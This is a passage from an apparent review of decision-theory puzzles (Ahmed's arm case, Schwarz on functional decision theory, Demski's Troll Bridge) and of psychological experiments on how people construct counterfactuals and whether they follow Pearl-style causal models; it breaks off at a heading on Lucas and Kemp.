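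Causal decision theory has trouble when an agent is certain that earlier events have determined her choice. Kment discusses a case from Arif Ahmed in which the agent can raise her arm or keep it down, and each action counts as a different bet on a proposition P. P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature guarantee that she will keep her arm down.

| | If P is true | If P is false |
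|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep arm down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Raising her arm pays $9 more whether P is true or false. Since she can't affect P, a causal decision theorist who holds the past fixed has to recommend raising it. But she is certain that the past and the laws determine what she does. If she raises her arm, P is false and she loses $1, and if she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1. Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should keep it down.

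Kment's solution combines the two theories. The agent should reason evidentially on the assumption that facts beyond its influence determine its choice, and causally on the assumption that they don't. It should weight the two results by how likely it thinks each assumption is. If an agent is certain that code written before it faced a decision determines its choice, this view implies that it should reason evidentially.

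### Schwarz's objections to functional decision theory

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares and published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He finds some of functional decision theory's recommendations absurd. For example, if you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never face a similar threat again, the theory still recommends refusing, because blackmailers are less likely to target people who would refuse. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so it is too late to avoid that. He admits that this objection rests only on his own judgement, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not share.

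His more technical objection concerns the supposition itself. Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent to suppose that a mathematical function has an output that it doesn't in fact have. They leave open how to calculate what would follow, and Schwarz sees three obstacles:

- In proofs like the one about the largest prime, mathematicians accept everything that follows from an impossible supposition. If the agent did the same, she could conclude that taking both boxes would leave the opaque box empty, and also that it would leave a million dollars in it.
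- If she stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something that contradicts them, her degrees of confidence no longer obey the laws of probability.
- The function has outputs for many different problems. If she changes its output for one problem, it is unclear whether its outputs for the others should stay the same. If they don't, she might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

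He suggests an easier supposition: "I am the kind of agent who takes one box." Such agents could exist, so this supposition doesn't require impossible mathematics. But it means dropping the assumption that the agent is certain which theory she follows.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their theory mainly by arguing that agents who follow it end up better off. Schwarz answers that this depends on what we compare. Of two people who have both received the blackmailer's letter, the one who pays does better, though a person who would refuse may do better over her whole life because she receives fewer letters. But an agent who cares about other people, or is too proud to give in, can get many of the same benefits while following causal decision theory.

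Schwarz also gives a case where he thinks followers of functional decision theory do worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory recommended not having children, he might never have existed. He would rather exist miserably than not exist, so he should have children, according to the theory.

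One reader replied that if the predictions are perfect, the cases where functional decision theory does badly can't happen. A blackmailer who predicts perfectly would never threaten someone who was going to refuse. The man's case is also impossible, because his ancestors would all need the same reason to have children, and the first of them could not have had it. With imperfect predictors, the bad cases are possible but rarer than the good ones, so followers of the theory still do better on average. Schwarz answered that he had always meant imperfect predictors. He agreed that selfish followers of the theory often do better on average across a population, but denied that this is the right test. He would compare how well agents do in each decision problem, however they came to face it.

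Another reply, which a reader quoted to Schwarz, is that a person facing blackmail can't assume she is real. She may be a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's prediction, and if she refuses, the real person will never be threatened. Schwarz responded that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The dispute may be about whether someone should choose the best act for the situation she is in or the best policy for situations she might have been in. But even someone who prefers policies needs an answer to the technical objection before she can work out what functional decision theory recommends.

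### Demski and the troll

Abram Demski, a decision theory researcher, suggests that people have looked too hard for the one correct way to make impossible suppositions. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he compares counterfactuals to probabilities. The laws of probability require a person's degrees of confidence to fit together, but they don't determine how confident that person should be of rain tomorrow. Demski wants to treat an agent's counterfactual beliefs as similarly subjective and look for the rules that make them coherent.

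One rule is that counterfactuals must agree with what actually happens. If an agent believes she would get $10 by crossing a bridge, and she crosses it but doesn't get $10, her belief was false. Demski also thinks that what an agent expects to happen if she were to do something should equal what she expects given that she does it, as in evidential decision theory. Otherwise, he argues, someone could sell her a "Dutch book", a set of bets that she finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee a loss.

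But he doesn't think agents should *calculate* their counterfactual expectations from their conditional ones, because of a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent gets $10 for crossing a bridge and nothing for staying put. A troll under the bridge will blow it up, costing her $10, if she crosses and her axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent. If the axioms are consistent, as nearly everyone believes, she should simply cross. But suppose that she acts on whatever she can prove about her options and also follows the chicken rule. She can then reason like this:

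1. Suppose I can prove that if I cross, I lose $10.
2. Suppose I cross anyway. Then either I proved that crossing was better than staying, or I proved that I wouldn't cross and the chicken rule made me do it.
3. In either case, my axioms have led to a contradiction, so they are inconsistent.
4. So the troll blows up the bridge, and I lose $10.
5. Therefore, if I can prove that crossing loses $10, then crossing does lose $10.

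By Löb's theorem, she can now prove that crossing loses $10, so she doesn't cross. Demski finds it alarming that she refuses no matter how confident she is that her axioms are consistent. An agent who refused to cross because she thought the axioms were probably inconsistent would at least be acting sensibly on her beliefs.

Demski blocks the argument at the second step. Suppose the agent acts on her counterfactual expectations, and these expect a $10 gain from crossing. In the imagined case where she has proved that crossing loses $10, she may still cross, because her counterfactual expectations need not match the proof. Her crossing would then not indicate that her axioms are inconsistent, so the bridge would stay up. The argument therefore never gives her a proof that crossing is bad, and her conditional expectation of crossing can also be $10. The two expectations agree in reality and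 differ only in an imaginary case, so nobody can Dutch-book her.

The harder part is to find rules that bring the two expectations together without making them identical. Demski illustrates the difficulty with a repeated version of Newcomb's problem, where the small box holds $1, the big box may hold $10, and the predictor is perfect. Suppose an agent believes, like a causal decision theorist, that taking both boxes always yields $1 more than taking one. She takes only the big box, gets $10, and concludes that she would have got $11 by taking both. Demski thinks she would have got $1. But the only rule she has to obey concerns the choice she made, so she can keep her belief about the other choice forever.

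Demski considers replacing the agent's counterfactual beliefs with something like conditional bets, which are cancelled and refunded if the condition turns out false. A bet on what she would get by taking both boxes would then count only when she takes both. But ordinary conditional probabilities depend on what the agent can prove, which would bring back the Troll Bridge problem. Demski says he hasn't yet constructed a set of rules that does everything he wants. His proposal still shows that an agent can take proofs fully seriously as evidence about what is true without letting them determine what she thinks would happen if she acted differently.

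### Can anyone explain counterfactuals from outside?

Chris Leong, who writes about decision theory, doubts that any theory can explain counterfactuals without already using them. Suppose someone asks why we shouldn't believe that the world would explode if we posted a comment online. The natural answer, that people who form such beliefs would make worse decisions, is itself a counterfactual judgement, because it compares what would happen under different ways of reasoning. An agent who starts with a strange set of possibilities may also use them to judge her own method and conclude that it works well.

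Goodman met a similar circle when he tried to say which facts a reasoner may keep. Leong doesn't think his own circle is fatal, because he thinks that all justification is eventually circular. He sees counterfactual thinking as a basic part of how people understand the world, which evolution has shaped to be useful. He offered a $1,000 prize for the best discussion of the idea, and people raised several objections to it:

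- A counterfactual is only what a model predicts for an input that nobody has observed. Any agent that can make predictions can therefore evaluate counterfactuals too. Leong answered that a predictive model already relies on counterfactuals.
- All knowledge involves some circularity, so counterfactuals are not special. Leong thought they were harder to avoid than most other concepts.
- Bad arguments can be circular too. Nobody would accept "you owe me £1,000 because you owe me £1,000".
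- Good counterfactual reasoning may just be good reasoning about the subject in question. If someone makes a silly claim about what would be true if the Earth were flat, the fault lies in her geography, so a general theory of counterfactuals wouldn't help her.

The objection about bad arguments seems the most serious. If circular support is acceptable, Leong needs a way to tell a good circle from a bad one, and he admits he doesn't know how to do this in general. But even if his claim is right, it doesn't make every method equally good. A reasoner who already accepts some counterfactuals can use them to criticise others, just as Lewis used clear cases to work out which kind of similarity matters.

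A supporter of evidential decision theory gave a more deflationary reply to Leong. He compared "if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy" to the word "chair". In his view, people share a rough understanding of such phrases because it helps them communicate, but that understanding has no implications for how they should act. He held that an agent only needs to know how likely each outcome is, given each option, to make a decision.

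Using conditional probabilities avoids impossible suppositions only if the agent is unsure what she will do. The usual formula for the probability of C given A divides by the probability of A, which is impossible if that probability is zero. If the five-and-ten robot is certain it will take the five, the formula gives no value for taking the ten. Schwarz notes that many philosophers reject the formula as a definition and allow some conditional probabilities even when A has probability zero. But Williamson points out that this doesn't help if A is false in every possibility the probabilities cover. Any C and its negation would then both have probability 1 given A, although their probabilities are supposed to add up to 1.

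An ideal reasoner who is certain of every mathematical truth and knows her own program is certain what she will do before she decides, so she takes none of her other options in any possibility she considers. The evidential method therefore works better for a reasoner who hasn't yet worked out her own choice than for one who knows everything that follows from her program.

Some machines can't determine their own output in advance. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes one that queries an oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. A fixed answer would always be wrong, because the machine outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer at random, giving each output a probability of one half. The machine can then condition on either output without dividing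 by zero. But a robot whose only goal is to get the larger bill has no reason to contradict predictions about itself, so any uncertainty about its choice has to come from calculations it hasn't finished.

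## Which parts of reality do people change when they imagine alternatives?

The closest-worlds theory and causal models both start from a given antecedent. But when people think about a missed flight or a death in the family, they have to choose for themselves which fact to imagine otherwise. They could choose almost any fact, but psychologists have found that their choices are quite predictable.

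### Missed flights and a fatal drive

In *The Simulation Heuristic*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1981) told students about two men, Mr Crane and Mr Tees, who share a car to the airport. A traffic jam delays them, and they arrive thirty minutes after both their flights should have left. Crane learns that his flight left on time, while Tees learns that his was late and left five minutes ago. 96 per cent of the students said Tees would be more upset.

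Both men missed their flights, and both expected to, so Tees lost no more than Crane and had no higher hopes. Kahneman and Tversky think Tees would be more upset because it is easier to imagine him arriving five minutes earlier than Crane arriving thirty minutes earlier. They suggest that people answer many questions by imagining a course of events, much as one might run a computer simulation, and noticing how easily it leads to a particular outcome. They call this shortcut the simulation heuristic. People may use it to guess whether two friends who have never met will get on. They may also use it to judge whether one event caused another, by imagining that the first event didn't happen and seeing whether the second still does.

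The starting point for such a simulation isn't always obvious. Someone wondering what would follow from a civil war in Saudi Arabia could add the war to her picture of the world and change as little else as possible. Or she could first adjust her picture of Saudi politics until a civil war would be unsurprising. The same choice arises with the silent smoke alarm, where a reasoner can imagine that somebody disabled it or backtrack to its causes.

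To find out which facts people change, Kahneman and Tversky gave students a story about a banker, Mr Jones, who dies while driving home from work. He brakes hard at an amber light that he could easily have driven through. When the light changes he sets off, and a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits his car at top speed. In one version, Jones had left work early to do some chores but took his usual route. In the other, he had left at the usual time but took an unusual route along the shore to enjoy the view. The students had to complete a thought that his family might have had, beginning "If only...". Their first answers changed the following facts:

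| Fact changed | Left early, usual route | Left on time, unusual route |
|---|---|---|
| Route | 8 | 33 |
| Time of leaving | 16 | 2 |
| Stopping at the amber light | 19 | 14 |
| The teenager's being there | 18 | 13 |
| Something else | 1 | 3 |

The columns add up to slightly more than the group sizes reported in the paper (61 and 62 students), but the pattern is clear. Of the 59 answers that changed the route or the time, 49 replaced something unusual with something normal. The effect was stronger for the route (33 of 35) than for the time (16 of 24).

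Kahneman and Tversky compare these changes to cross-country skiing. A "downhill" change removes something surprising from the story, an "uphill" change adds something unlikely, and a "horizontal" change replaces one arbitrary value with another. People prefer downhill changes. No student made the horizontal change of supposing that Jones had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier, although he would then have driven through safely. This suggests that people don't undo an accident by removing the least likely event it required, which here was both vehicles reaching the junction at the same moment.

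The answers about the amber light fit the downhill rule less well. In the story, Jones's family knew that he often braked like this, so the 33 students who wished he had driven through were replacing a habit with an exception. Perhaps they chose the light because stopping there was one of the last things Jones did and was entirely up to him.

Few students imagined the teenager absent, even though his driving was the obvious cause of the crash. Kahneman and Tversky explain this with a "focus rule", which says that people tend to change something about whoever they are thinking about. They tested the rule with a version that named the teenager Tom and described how he had quarrelled with his father, grabbed the car keys and driven off. When students completed the thought as Tom's relatives might, 68 per cent removed him from the scene, usually by keeping the keys out of his reach. Only 28 per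 cent of those answering as Jones's relatives mentioned him.

A preference for downhill changes could also lead to bad planning. A plan is a series of steps that each seem likely to succeed, so it is easy to imagine the plan going well. But if a plan has 50 independent steps, each 98 per cent likely to succeed, the chance that at least one fails is about 64 per cent. Kahneman and Tversky suspected that people who judge plans by simulating them would therefore be too optimistic, though they had not yet tested this.

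### How an event brings its alternatives to mind

Kahneman and Miller (1986) argue in *Norm Theory* that people often judge how normal an event is only after it happens, by comparing it with whatever it brings to mind. In their example, a restaurant customer notices a man at the next table wince as he tastes his soup. A second guest then tastes soup from the same tureen and stifles a cry. The customer may not have predicted the cry, but it doesn't surprise him, because it reminds him of the wince and the two make sense together.

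On their theory, an event calls up memories and imagined alternatives, some more strongly than others. For each value a feature of the event could have had, we add up how strongly these memories and alternatives support it. A value's normality is its total divided by the total for the best-supported value. For example, if Jones's drive calls up his usual route four times as strongly as the shore road, the usual route has a normality of 1 and the shore road 0.25.

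Normality in this sense differs from probability. If Jones's family remember that he sometimes drove through the park, the park route becomes more normal without making the shore road less normal. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so if one route becomes more probable, the others must become less probable overall. A combination of events can also be more normal than one of its parts. Hearing that the favourite lost the first set of a tennis match may be more surprising than hearing that she lost the first set but won the match, even though the combination can't be more probable.

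The imagined alternatives keep some features of the event and change others. Kahneman and Miller call the features that people readily change "mutable", and they suggest several things besides unusualness that make a feature mutable:

- People prefer to imagine improvements. In a card game, the researcher D. Read asked people to change the result by replacing one card. Most strengthened the losing hand instead of weakening the winning one.
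- People change effects more readily than causes. Participants saw the body weights of ten weightlifters and the most that each had lifted. The numbers rose together until the tenth lifter, who broke the pattern. Of the participants who corrected one of his two numbers, 86 per cent changed the weight he had lifted.
- People change the second of two things more readily than the first. Told to replace one letter in the pair XF, most people replace the F.

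The weightlifting study is weaker evidence about counterfactuals than the others because the participants were correcting a suspicious entry in a table. To imagine a death being avoided, someone has to change something that came before it, which is the opposite of what the participants did.

Kahneman and Miller also predicted that misfortunes would be more upsetting when people could easily imagine avoiding them. They asked participants to compare pairs of people who had suffered the same misfortune:

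| Misfortune | Who would feel worse | Share who agreed | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car accident | The driver on a route he takes only for a change of scenery, not the driver on his regular route | 82% | 92 |
| Robbery by a hitch-hiker | The driver who almost never picks up hitch-hikers, not the one who often does | 88% | 138 |
| Missing a gain of $1,200 | The investor who sold the better shares, not the one who considered buying them but didn't | 92% | 138 |

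Regret is different from expecting others to blame you. In the hitch-hiker case, 77 per cent of respondents thought that people would more severely criticise the driver who often picked up hitch-hikers.

The finding about unusual behaviour has held up in newer studies. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) reports two studies, with 684 participants in total, that successfully replicated classic experiments comparing exceptional and routine behaviour. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

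Comparisons like these have two weaknesses. Participants see both people side by side, so they can easily guess which difference is supposed to matter, and they report what they think others would feel. Experiments by Miller and Cathy McFarland, which Kahneman and Miller describe, avoided the first problem because each participant read about only one victim. In one experiment, a robber had shot and badly injured a man in a shop, and participants decided how much compensation the victim should get. They recommended over $100,000 more when he had gone to that shop only because his usual one was closed. They thought a shooting was equally unlikely in either shop, so probability doesn't explain the difference. In another, a man survived a plane crash but died of exposure on his way to safety. Participants awarded his family more if he had got within a quarter of a mile of safety than if he had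 still been 75 miles away.

If people treat easily changed facts as more important causes, they may also blame victims unfairly. People describing a crime often take the attacker's behaviour for granted and concentrate on what the victim did. The victim's actions are then the easiest to imagine differently, and Kahneman and Miller suggest that this can make her seem responsible for what happened to her.

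### Actions, choices and the last card

In *The Rational Imagination* (2005), Ruth Byrne argues that people tend to change actions, events that someone could control, exceptional events, and the last in a series of unconnected events. She thinks this happens because people can keep only a few possibilities in mind at once. Some facts bring a second possibility to mind as soon as people understand them, and people can easily switch to a possibility they already have in mind.

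When people hear that an investor sold his shares, they think about him both with the shares and without them. When they hear that he kept them, they may think only about him with the shares. They can therefore imagine him keeping shares he sold more easily than selling shares he kept. Similarly, people think of the usual route when they hear about an unusual one, but hearing about the usual route doesn't remind them of every possible exception.

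People also tend to imagine alternatives to events that someone could control. In a story that Girotto, Legrenzi and Rizzo used in 1991, a man stops at a bar and is held up by a flock of sheep on his way home, among other delays, and he arrives too late to save his wife. Most people imagine that he had not stopped at the bar, rather than that the sheep had not blocked the road. According to Byrne, a choice brings to mind what the person could or should have done instead.

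The order of events affects which one people imagine changing. In a game used to show this, two players each pick a card and win if the colours match. Jones picks a black card, then Brady picks a red one, and they lose. Most people think "if only Brady had picked black", although they would also have won if Jones had picked red. Byrne argues that people treat the first card as settled and imagine alternatives only to the second. She and her colleagues tested this in 2000 with a version in which Jones first picks a red card, a technical fault stops the game, and he picks a black card when it restarts. This gives people a ready alternative to Jones's card, and their tendency to change Brady's largely disappears.

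This explanation of the tendencies risks being circular if the only sign that people have two possibilities in mind is that they readily switch between them. The restarted card game helps because it supplies the second possibility directly. Santamaría, Espino and Byrne (2005) also found separate evidence in reading times. People read "there were no roses and there were no lilies" faster after "if there had been roses, there would have been lilies" than after the same conditional with "if there were roses". This suggests that a counterfactual brings the actual facts to mind as well as the imagined ones. But it doesn't show that hearing about an action brings two possibilities to mind while hearing about an inaction brings only one.

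In 2007, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a summary of Byrne's book with replies from other researchers. Much of the debate was about whether these tendencies are rational, which is a separate question from whether they exist. Commentators also discussed how thoughts about causes relate to "if only" thoughts. People who read about Jones usually name the teenager as the cause of the crash, but wish that Jones had taken a different route. Byrne explains this by distinguishing causes from enabling conditions, which make an outcome possible without bringing it about. The route is an enabling condition, so it brings to mind two possibilities, one where Jones takes it and the crash happens, and one where he doesn't take it and there is no crash. The second possibility leads people to think "if only he had taken a different route".

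Another difficulty is that most of the evidence comes from people reading about strangers. Girotto, Ferrante, Pighin and Gonzalez (2007) compared readers with people who had actually made a choice and failed at the task that followed. The readers mostly wished that the character had chosen differently, while the people who had failed mostly changed something about the task, such as how much time they had. The preference for changing controllable actions may therefore have more to do with how people judge others than with how they learn from their own failures. What people wish had been different also depends on how much time has passed. Gilovich and Medvec (1995) found that when people look back over their lives, their greatest regrets are often about things they didn't do.

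### Likely alternatives and good ones

A doctor reluctantly gives a patient medicine because the chief surgeon has ordered it. If the medicine helps the patient, people usually say the surgeon's order forced the doctor to prescribe it. If it harms the patient, most say the order didn't force the doctor, even though it is just as strict. Jonathan Phillips and Joshua Knobe found this in 2009. *It's not what you did, it's what you could have done* (Bernhard, LeBaron and Phillips, 2021), a draft that had not been peer reviewed, sets out two possible explanations.

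One explanation is that people want to blame the doctor for the harm, so they deny that he had an excuse. Another is that people judge whether someone was forced by considering what else he could have done, and they give more weight to normal alternatives, where "normal" covers both what usually happens and what is good or sensible. Refusing to harm a patient is a good alternative, so it seems open to the doctor, but people tend to ignore the option of refusing to help one because it is bad.

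To separate these explanations, Bernhard and colleagues needed a case where nobody did anything wrong. They invented a reality television show on which Joe has to survive alone on a desert island for a month. He receives a pack of three items, and has to leave one behind. In both versions of the story he leaves a ring:

| | The other two items | What else Joe could have left |
|---|---|---|
| Normal alternative | A stuffed animal and an axe | The stuffed animal, which is also useless |
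| No normal alternative | An axe and a fishing pole | Only something useful |

In one form of the experiment, each participant read eight stories of this kind, four with a normal alternative and four without. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the contestant "had to" leave the item he left. In the other form, each participant saw only one version and answered on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants also rated how good and how unusual each alternative would have been.

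The researchers predicted that people would be more likely to say Joe had to leave the ring when every alternative meant giving up something useful, and they report that the results supported this. Across four studies, people thought a person had acted more freely when the alternatives seemed more normal to them, even when the person did exactly the same thing in each version. A desire to blame Joe can't explain the result, because leaving a ring behind harms nobody.

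But the result doesn't directly show which possibilities came to mind. "Joe had to leave the ring" can mean that he had to leave it to survive. Someone could think carefully about leaving the axe, see that it would be foolish, and agree with the sentence for that reason. The experiment shows that people set bad alternatives aside when they judge whether someone was forced, but they may do so after considering them.

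A 2017 study by Phillips and Fiery Cushman came closer to showing what people think of first. They asked participants whether various actions were possible for someone facing a practical problem, and made some of them answer very quickly. Those who answered quickly were more likely to call immoral actions impossible than those who had time to reflect. This suggests that people initially leave immoral actions out of the possibilities they consider, and can add them on reflection.

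Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Knobe (2017) turned the idea into a mathematical model of causal judgment. In their model, people imagine alternatives at random but are more likely to imagine normal ones. This bias is useful to someone looking for something worth doing next time, because she doesn't waste time on bizarre or terrible options. It is less useful to someone investigating an accident that had a bizarre cause.

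Bernhard and colleagues cite older research that pointed in this direction. In work by Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne, among others, people mostly imagined good actions in place of bad ones. But likely alternatives are not always good ones. On a road where most drivers break the speed limit, the likely alternative to driving carefully is speeding, while the good alternative to speeding is slowing down. A theory that combines the two kinds of normality needs a weight for each before it can predict which alternative people will imagine.

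### Putting a scenario together

After choosing a fact to change, a person imagining an alternative has to fill in the rest of the scene. Steven Byrnes (not Ruth Byrne), a researcher who writes about how the brain works, made an informal suggestion about this in an online comment. He thinks the brain has a large collection of generative models, which can predict what something looks like or how it behaves, and that it can quickly detect when two of them are compatible and join them into a larger model.

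His examples are a falling stationary rock and a spinning rubber wine glass. Nobody can imagine the rock, because the models of "falling" and "stationary" make contradictory predictions about the same thing. People can easily imagine the wine glass, even if they have never seen a rubber one. The model of rubber is mostly about texture, that of a wine glass is about shape and use, and that of spinning is about motion, so they don't conflict. To imagine something more elaborate, such as a bird as big as a blue whale, a person would start with that idea and add compatible details until any more would make the scene too contradictory.

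Byrnes offered this as a guess about people, without reporting an experiment, and said he had no opinion on how ideal reasoners should handle counterfactuals. The best evidence that people simulate imagined events comes from studies of much simpler scenes.

In experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and his colleagues, people watch animated billiard balls. Ball A hits ball B, which then either goes through a gate or misses it. Some participants judge whether A caused B to go through, and others judge whether B would have gone through if A had not been there. When the researchers tracked where people looked in a 2017 study, both groups often looked along the path B would have taken without the collision. People who only judged what actually happened to B rarely did this.

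The researchers also built a computer model that removes A and simulates B's path many times, with small random errors. Suppose B actually goes through the gate but misses it in 90 out of 100 simulated runs without A. The model then predicts that people will strongly agree that A caused B to go through. If B misses in only 10 runs, it predicts that they will mostly disagree. People's judgments followed these predictions closely. Kahneman and Tversky had already likened mental simulation in 1981 to running a statistical model many times to see how often it produces each outcome.

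These studies make it plausible that people have something like a working model of colliding balls and can run it from an altered starting point. But participants learned from the question which ball to remove, and everything else in the scene stayed the same. The studies therefore don't test the distinctive part of Byrnes's conjecture, that people build new scenes by joining separate models together.

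Compatibility also can't be the only thing that guides the imagination. Kahneman and Tversky ask why Crane, who can presumably imagine a unicorn, finds it hard to imagine avoiding a thirty-minute delay. A shorter traffic jam is compatible with everything he knows about traffic. Byrnes's proposal might explain which scenes a person can imagine, but not why some of them come to mind much more easily than others.

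In Goodman's match example, someone who imagines striking the match can add that it was dry or that it stayed unlit, but not both, so the imagined scene depends on which she adds first. If the research on normality is right, she will probably start with the match being dry, because matches are usually dry and usually light when struck. But a person who tries to strike a match that has spent the night in a puddle has to override that habit, and compatibility alone doesn't require her to.

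## Do people follow causal models when they work out what would have happened?

If people followed Pearl's method, then when they imagined that an event had turned out differently, they would assume that its causes stayed the same. Psychologists have tested this by describing simple systems, such as a machine or the hormones in a mouse, and asking what would have happened if one part had been different. Participants know little about made-up machines and mice, so they have to rely on the causal relations that the researchers describe.

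### Do people leave the causes alone?

Sloman and Lagnado (2002), in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, told students at the University of Texas about four events. A causes B and C, B and C each cause D, and D definitely occurred. Pearl's execution example has the same structure, with the captain's signal as A, the marksmen's shots as B and C, and the prisoner's death as D. The students answered two questions:

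- If B had not occurred, would D still have occurred?
- If B had not occurred, would A have occurred?

Under Pearl's method, the answer to both questions is yes, because removing B leaves A in place, A still causes C, and C is enough for D. Of the students who read the problem with the wording "A causes B", 80 per cent said yes about D and 79 per cent said yes about A. When the wording was "if A then B", only 57 per cent said yes about D and 36 per cent about A. The results were similar when the story was about a robot that either of two solar panels could activate.

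"If B had not occurred" leaves open why B would not have occurred. To see whether this matters, Sloman and Lagnado told 78 students at Brown University about a rocketship in which component A causes component B to operate. Of the students asked whether A would still operate if B "were not operating", 68 per cent said yes, compared with 89 per cent of those asked what would happen if B "were prevented from operating". Fewer than 6 per cent in either group thought that B would operate without A, so nearly everyone understood which component was the cause.

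Sloman and Lagnado concluded that most people obey "a rational rule of counterfactual inference". But when nothing in the question suggested an intervention, about a third of the students inferred that A would have stopped too. Similar experiments with the abstract problem and the robot showed only small, statistically insignificant increases when the researchers mentioned prevention, though the groups had about 20 people each.

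### "Failed" or "not operated"

Lance Rips found much more backtracking in four experiments published in 2010. According to Lucas and Kemp, he described machines whose components "usually" or "always" caused others to operate. In some machines two components had to work together to produce an effect, and in others either was enough. Grosu, Le and Ganea, in *Backwards counterfactuals and the closest possible world*, describe a device in which C operates only if A and B both do, and all the components are operating. Pearl's method implies that A would still have operated if C had not, but only about half of Rips's participants agreed.

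Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado point out in *Back on track* that people's answers also depended on how often the causes normally operated and whether the links were reliable. Pearl's method can't explain this, because it keeps the causes the same however rare or unreliable they are. Hiddleston's minimal-network theory, which keeps the causal laws and allows small changes to earlier events, does better. But Grosu and colleagues note that Rips's participants were often fairly evenly split, so his results don't clearly support that theory either.

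Edwards and Rips (2012), in *Explanations of Counterfactual Inferences*, tested whether the wording of the supposition matters. They showed 32 students at Northwestern University eight devices with the same layout as Sloman and Lagnado's four events. Some students considered what would have happened if a component "had not operated", and others if it "had failed". The researchers scored each answer 1 if the student said another component would have operated, −1 if it would not have, and 0 if it might or might not have.

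On the questions where Pearl's and Hiddleston's theories disagree, a positive score fits Pearl's theory. The average score was −0.27 for "not operated" and 0.17 for "failed", though the average for "failed" wasn't reliably different from zero. The students' explanations showed a similar contrast. In the "not operated" group, 65 per cent of explanations used the component's state to infer what its causes had done, compared with 32 per cent in the "failed" group. One such explanation began, "If B wasn't operating that would mean A wasn't working".

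The word "failed" suggests that something broke inside the component, which would explain why it didn't operate without any change to its causes. In another experiment, 32 new students chose from a list of reasons why a component might not have operated. When the links between components were unreliable, they tended to say that the cause had operated but the link hadn't worked this time. People can therefore use an unreliable link to explain the supposed event without supposing that earlier events were different.

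Edwards and Rips counted this explanation as support for Hiddleston's theory. But it implies that the cause would still have operated. Pearl's theory implies the same, so the explanation does little to decide between the two theories.

### Which question comes first

Rips and Edwards published related experiments in 2013. When everything in a device always worked and either B or C was enough to operate D, almost everyone said that A and D would not have operated if B had not. About 80 per cent of Sloman and Lagnado's participants had said the opposite about the same causal structure.

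Gerstenberg and colleagues suspected that question order was responsible. Sloman and Lagnado had asked about D before A, while Rips and Edwards had let participants choose the order, and most had started with A. Gerstenberg and colleagues first repeated the Rips and Edwards experiment with 40 people online. The average answers to its 72 questions correlated at 0.92 with the originals. On a device where D needed both B and C, 24 of the 40 people backtracked, and only 8 gave the answers that Pearl's theory predicts.

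They then gave each of 320 people a single device and controlled the order. Half answered about A, then C, then D, and the other half answered in reverse. Nobody could go back and change an answer. When either B or C was enough for D and everything was operating, the average answer about whether D would have operated without B was 0 if D came last and 0.5 if it came first, on the same scale from −1 to 1. Across all the devices, people's sets of answers fell into these groups:

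| Order of questions | Fits Hiddleston's theory | Fits Pearl's theory | Fits neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D | 36 | 42 | 82 |
| D, C, A | 15 | 68 | 77 |

Neither theory predicts that the order should matter, and about half of the participants gave answers that fit neither.

Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people consider only part of the system at a time. Someone asked first whether D would have operated without B can see that C would be enough, and answer yes without thinking about A. When she is then asked about A, she has already assumed that C would operate without B, so she can say either that A operated and B was faulty, or that A didn't operate and C somehow started by itself. Someone asked about A first has to explain immediately why B didn't operate. If she does so by supposing that A didn't operate either, she will probably conclude that C and D wouldn't have operated.

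Lucas and Kemp offer a different explanation, based on what people expect from a conversation. If the supposition about B is an intervention, it has no bearing on A, so a question about A seems pointless. People who hear that question first may look for another interpretation. After a question about one of B's effects, the question about A makes more sense, because it brings out the contrast between what B influences and what it doesn't. We can't tell from these experiments whether participants reasoned differently about the same supposition or understood the question differently.

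### Explaining the supposed event

On a dry day, Bill isn't carrying an umbrella. If he were carrying one, would it still be dry? Pearl's method gives "yes", since handing Bill an umbrella wouldn't make it rain. Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann, in *Causal Explanation and Fact Mutability in Counterfactual Reasoning*, doubt that everyone would find this clearly true, because the most obvious reason for Bill to carry an umbrella is that it is raining.

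Dehghani and colleagues argue that people often want an explanation of the supposed event, which can make them less likely to treat it as an intervention. They also argue that people are more reluctant to give up some facts than others, whatever those facts' place in the causal system. They report experimental evidence that both tendencies affect how people interpret counterfactuals. They don't want to replace intervention with another procedure, because they think a person's judgment results from several tendencies that can conflict.

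As Lucas and Kemp describe the theory, people backtrack when the supposed event would be surprising given its causes. They change the causes until the event is no longer surprising, and if the new causes are surprising too, they change the causes of those. For example, Bill's umbrella would be surprising on a dry day, so they imagine rain. Rain needs no special explanation, so they can stop there. Lucas and Kemp object that exact predictions are hard to derive from the theory because it doesn't specify how much surprise people will tolerate or when they will change several causes together.

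Han, Jiménez-Leal and Sloman (2014) propose more specifically, in *Conditions for Backtracking with Counterfactual Conditionals*, that people backtrack if and only if they need to do so to make a counterfactual true. Suppose John is drinking at a party, and someone says that if he weren't drinking, he wouldn't have brought a gift. Drinking doesn't cause people to bring gifts, so a listener can make sense of the remark only by assuming that John wouldn't have been at the party. If the speaker says instead that John wouldn't be acting wildly, the listener doesn't need that assumption, because drinking can directly cause wild behavior.

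To test this without relying on what people know about parties, Han and colleagues described a device to 73 students. None of its components was operating, and the students had to judge whether component A would be operating, given the statement "if B were operating, then C would be operating". For 37 students, A caused both B and C, so only A could explain why C would be operating if B were. Of these students, 25 said that A would be operating. For the other 36, B also caused C directly, and only 13 said so.

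The difference supports the idea that people backtrack to explain a connection. But about a third of each group gave the answer the proposal rules out, so "if and only if" seems too strong.

### Lucas and Kemp's model

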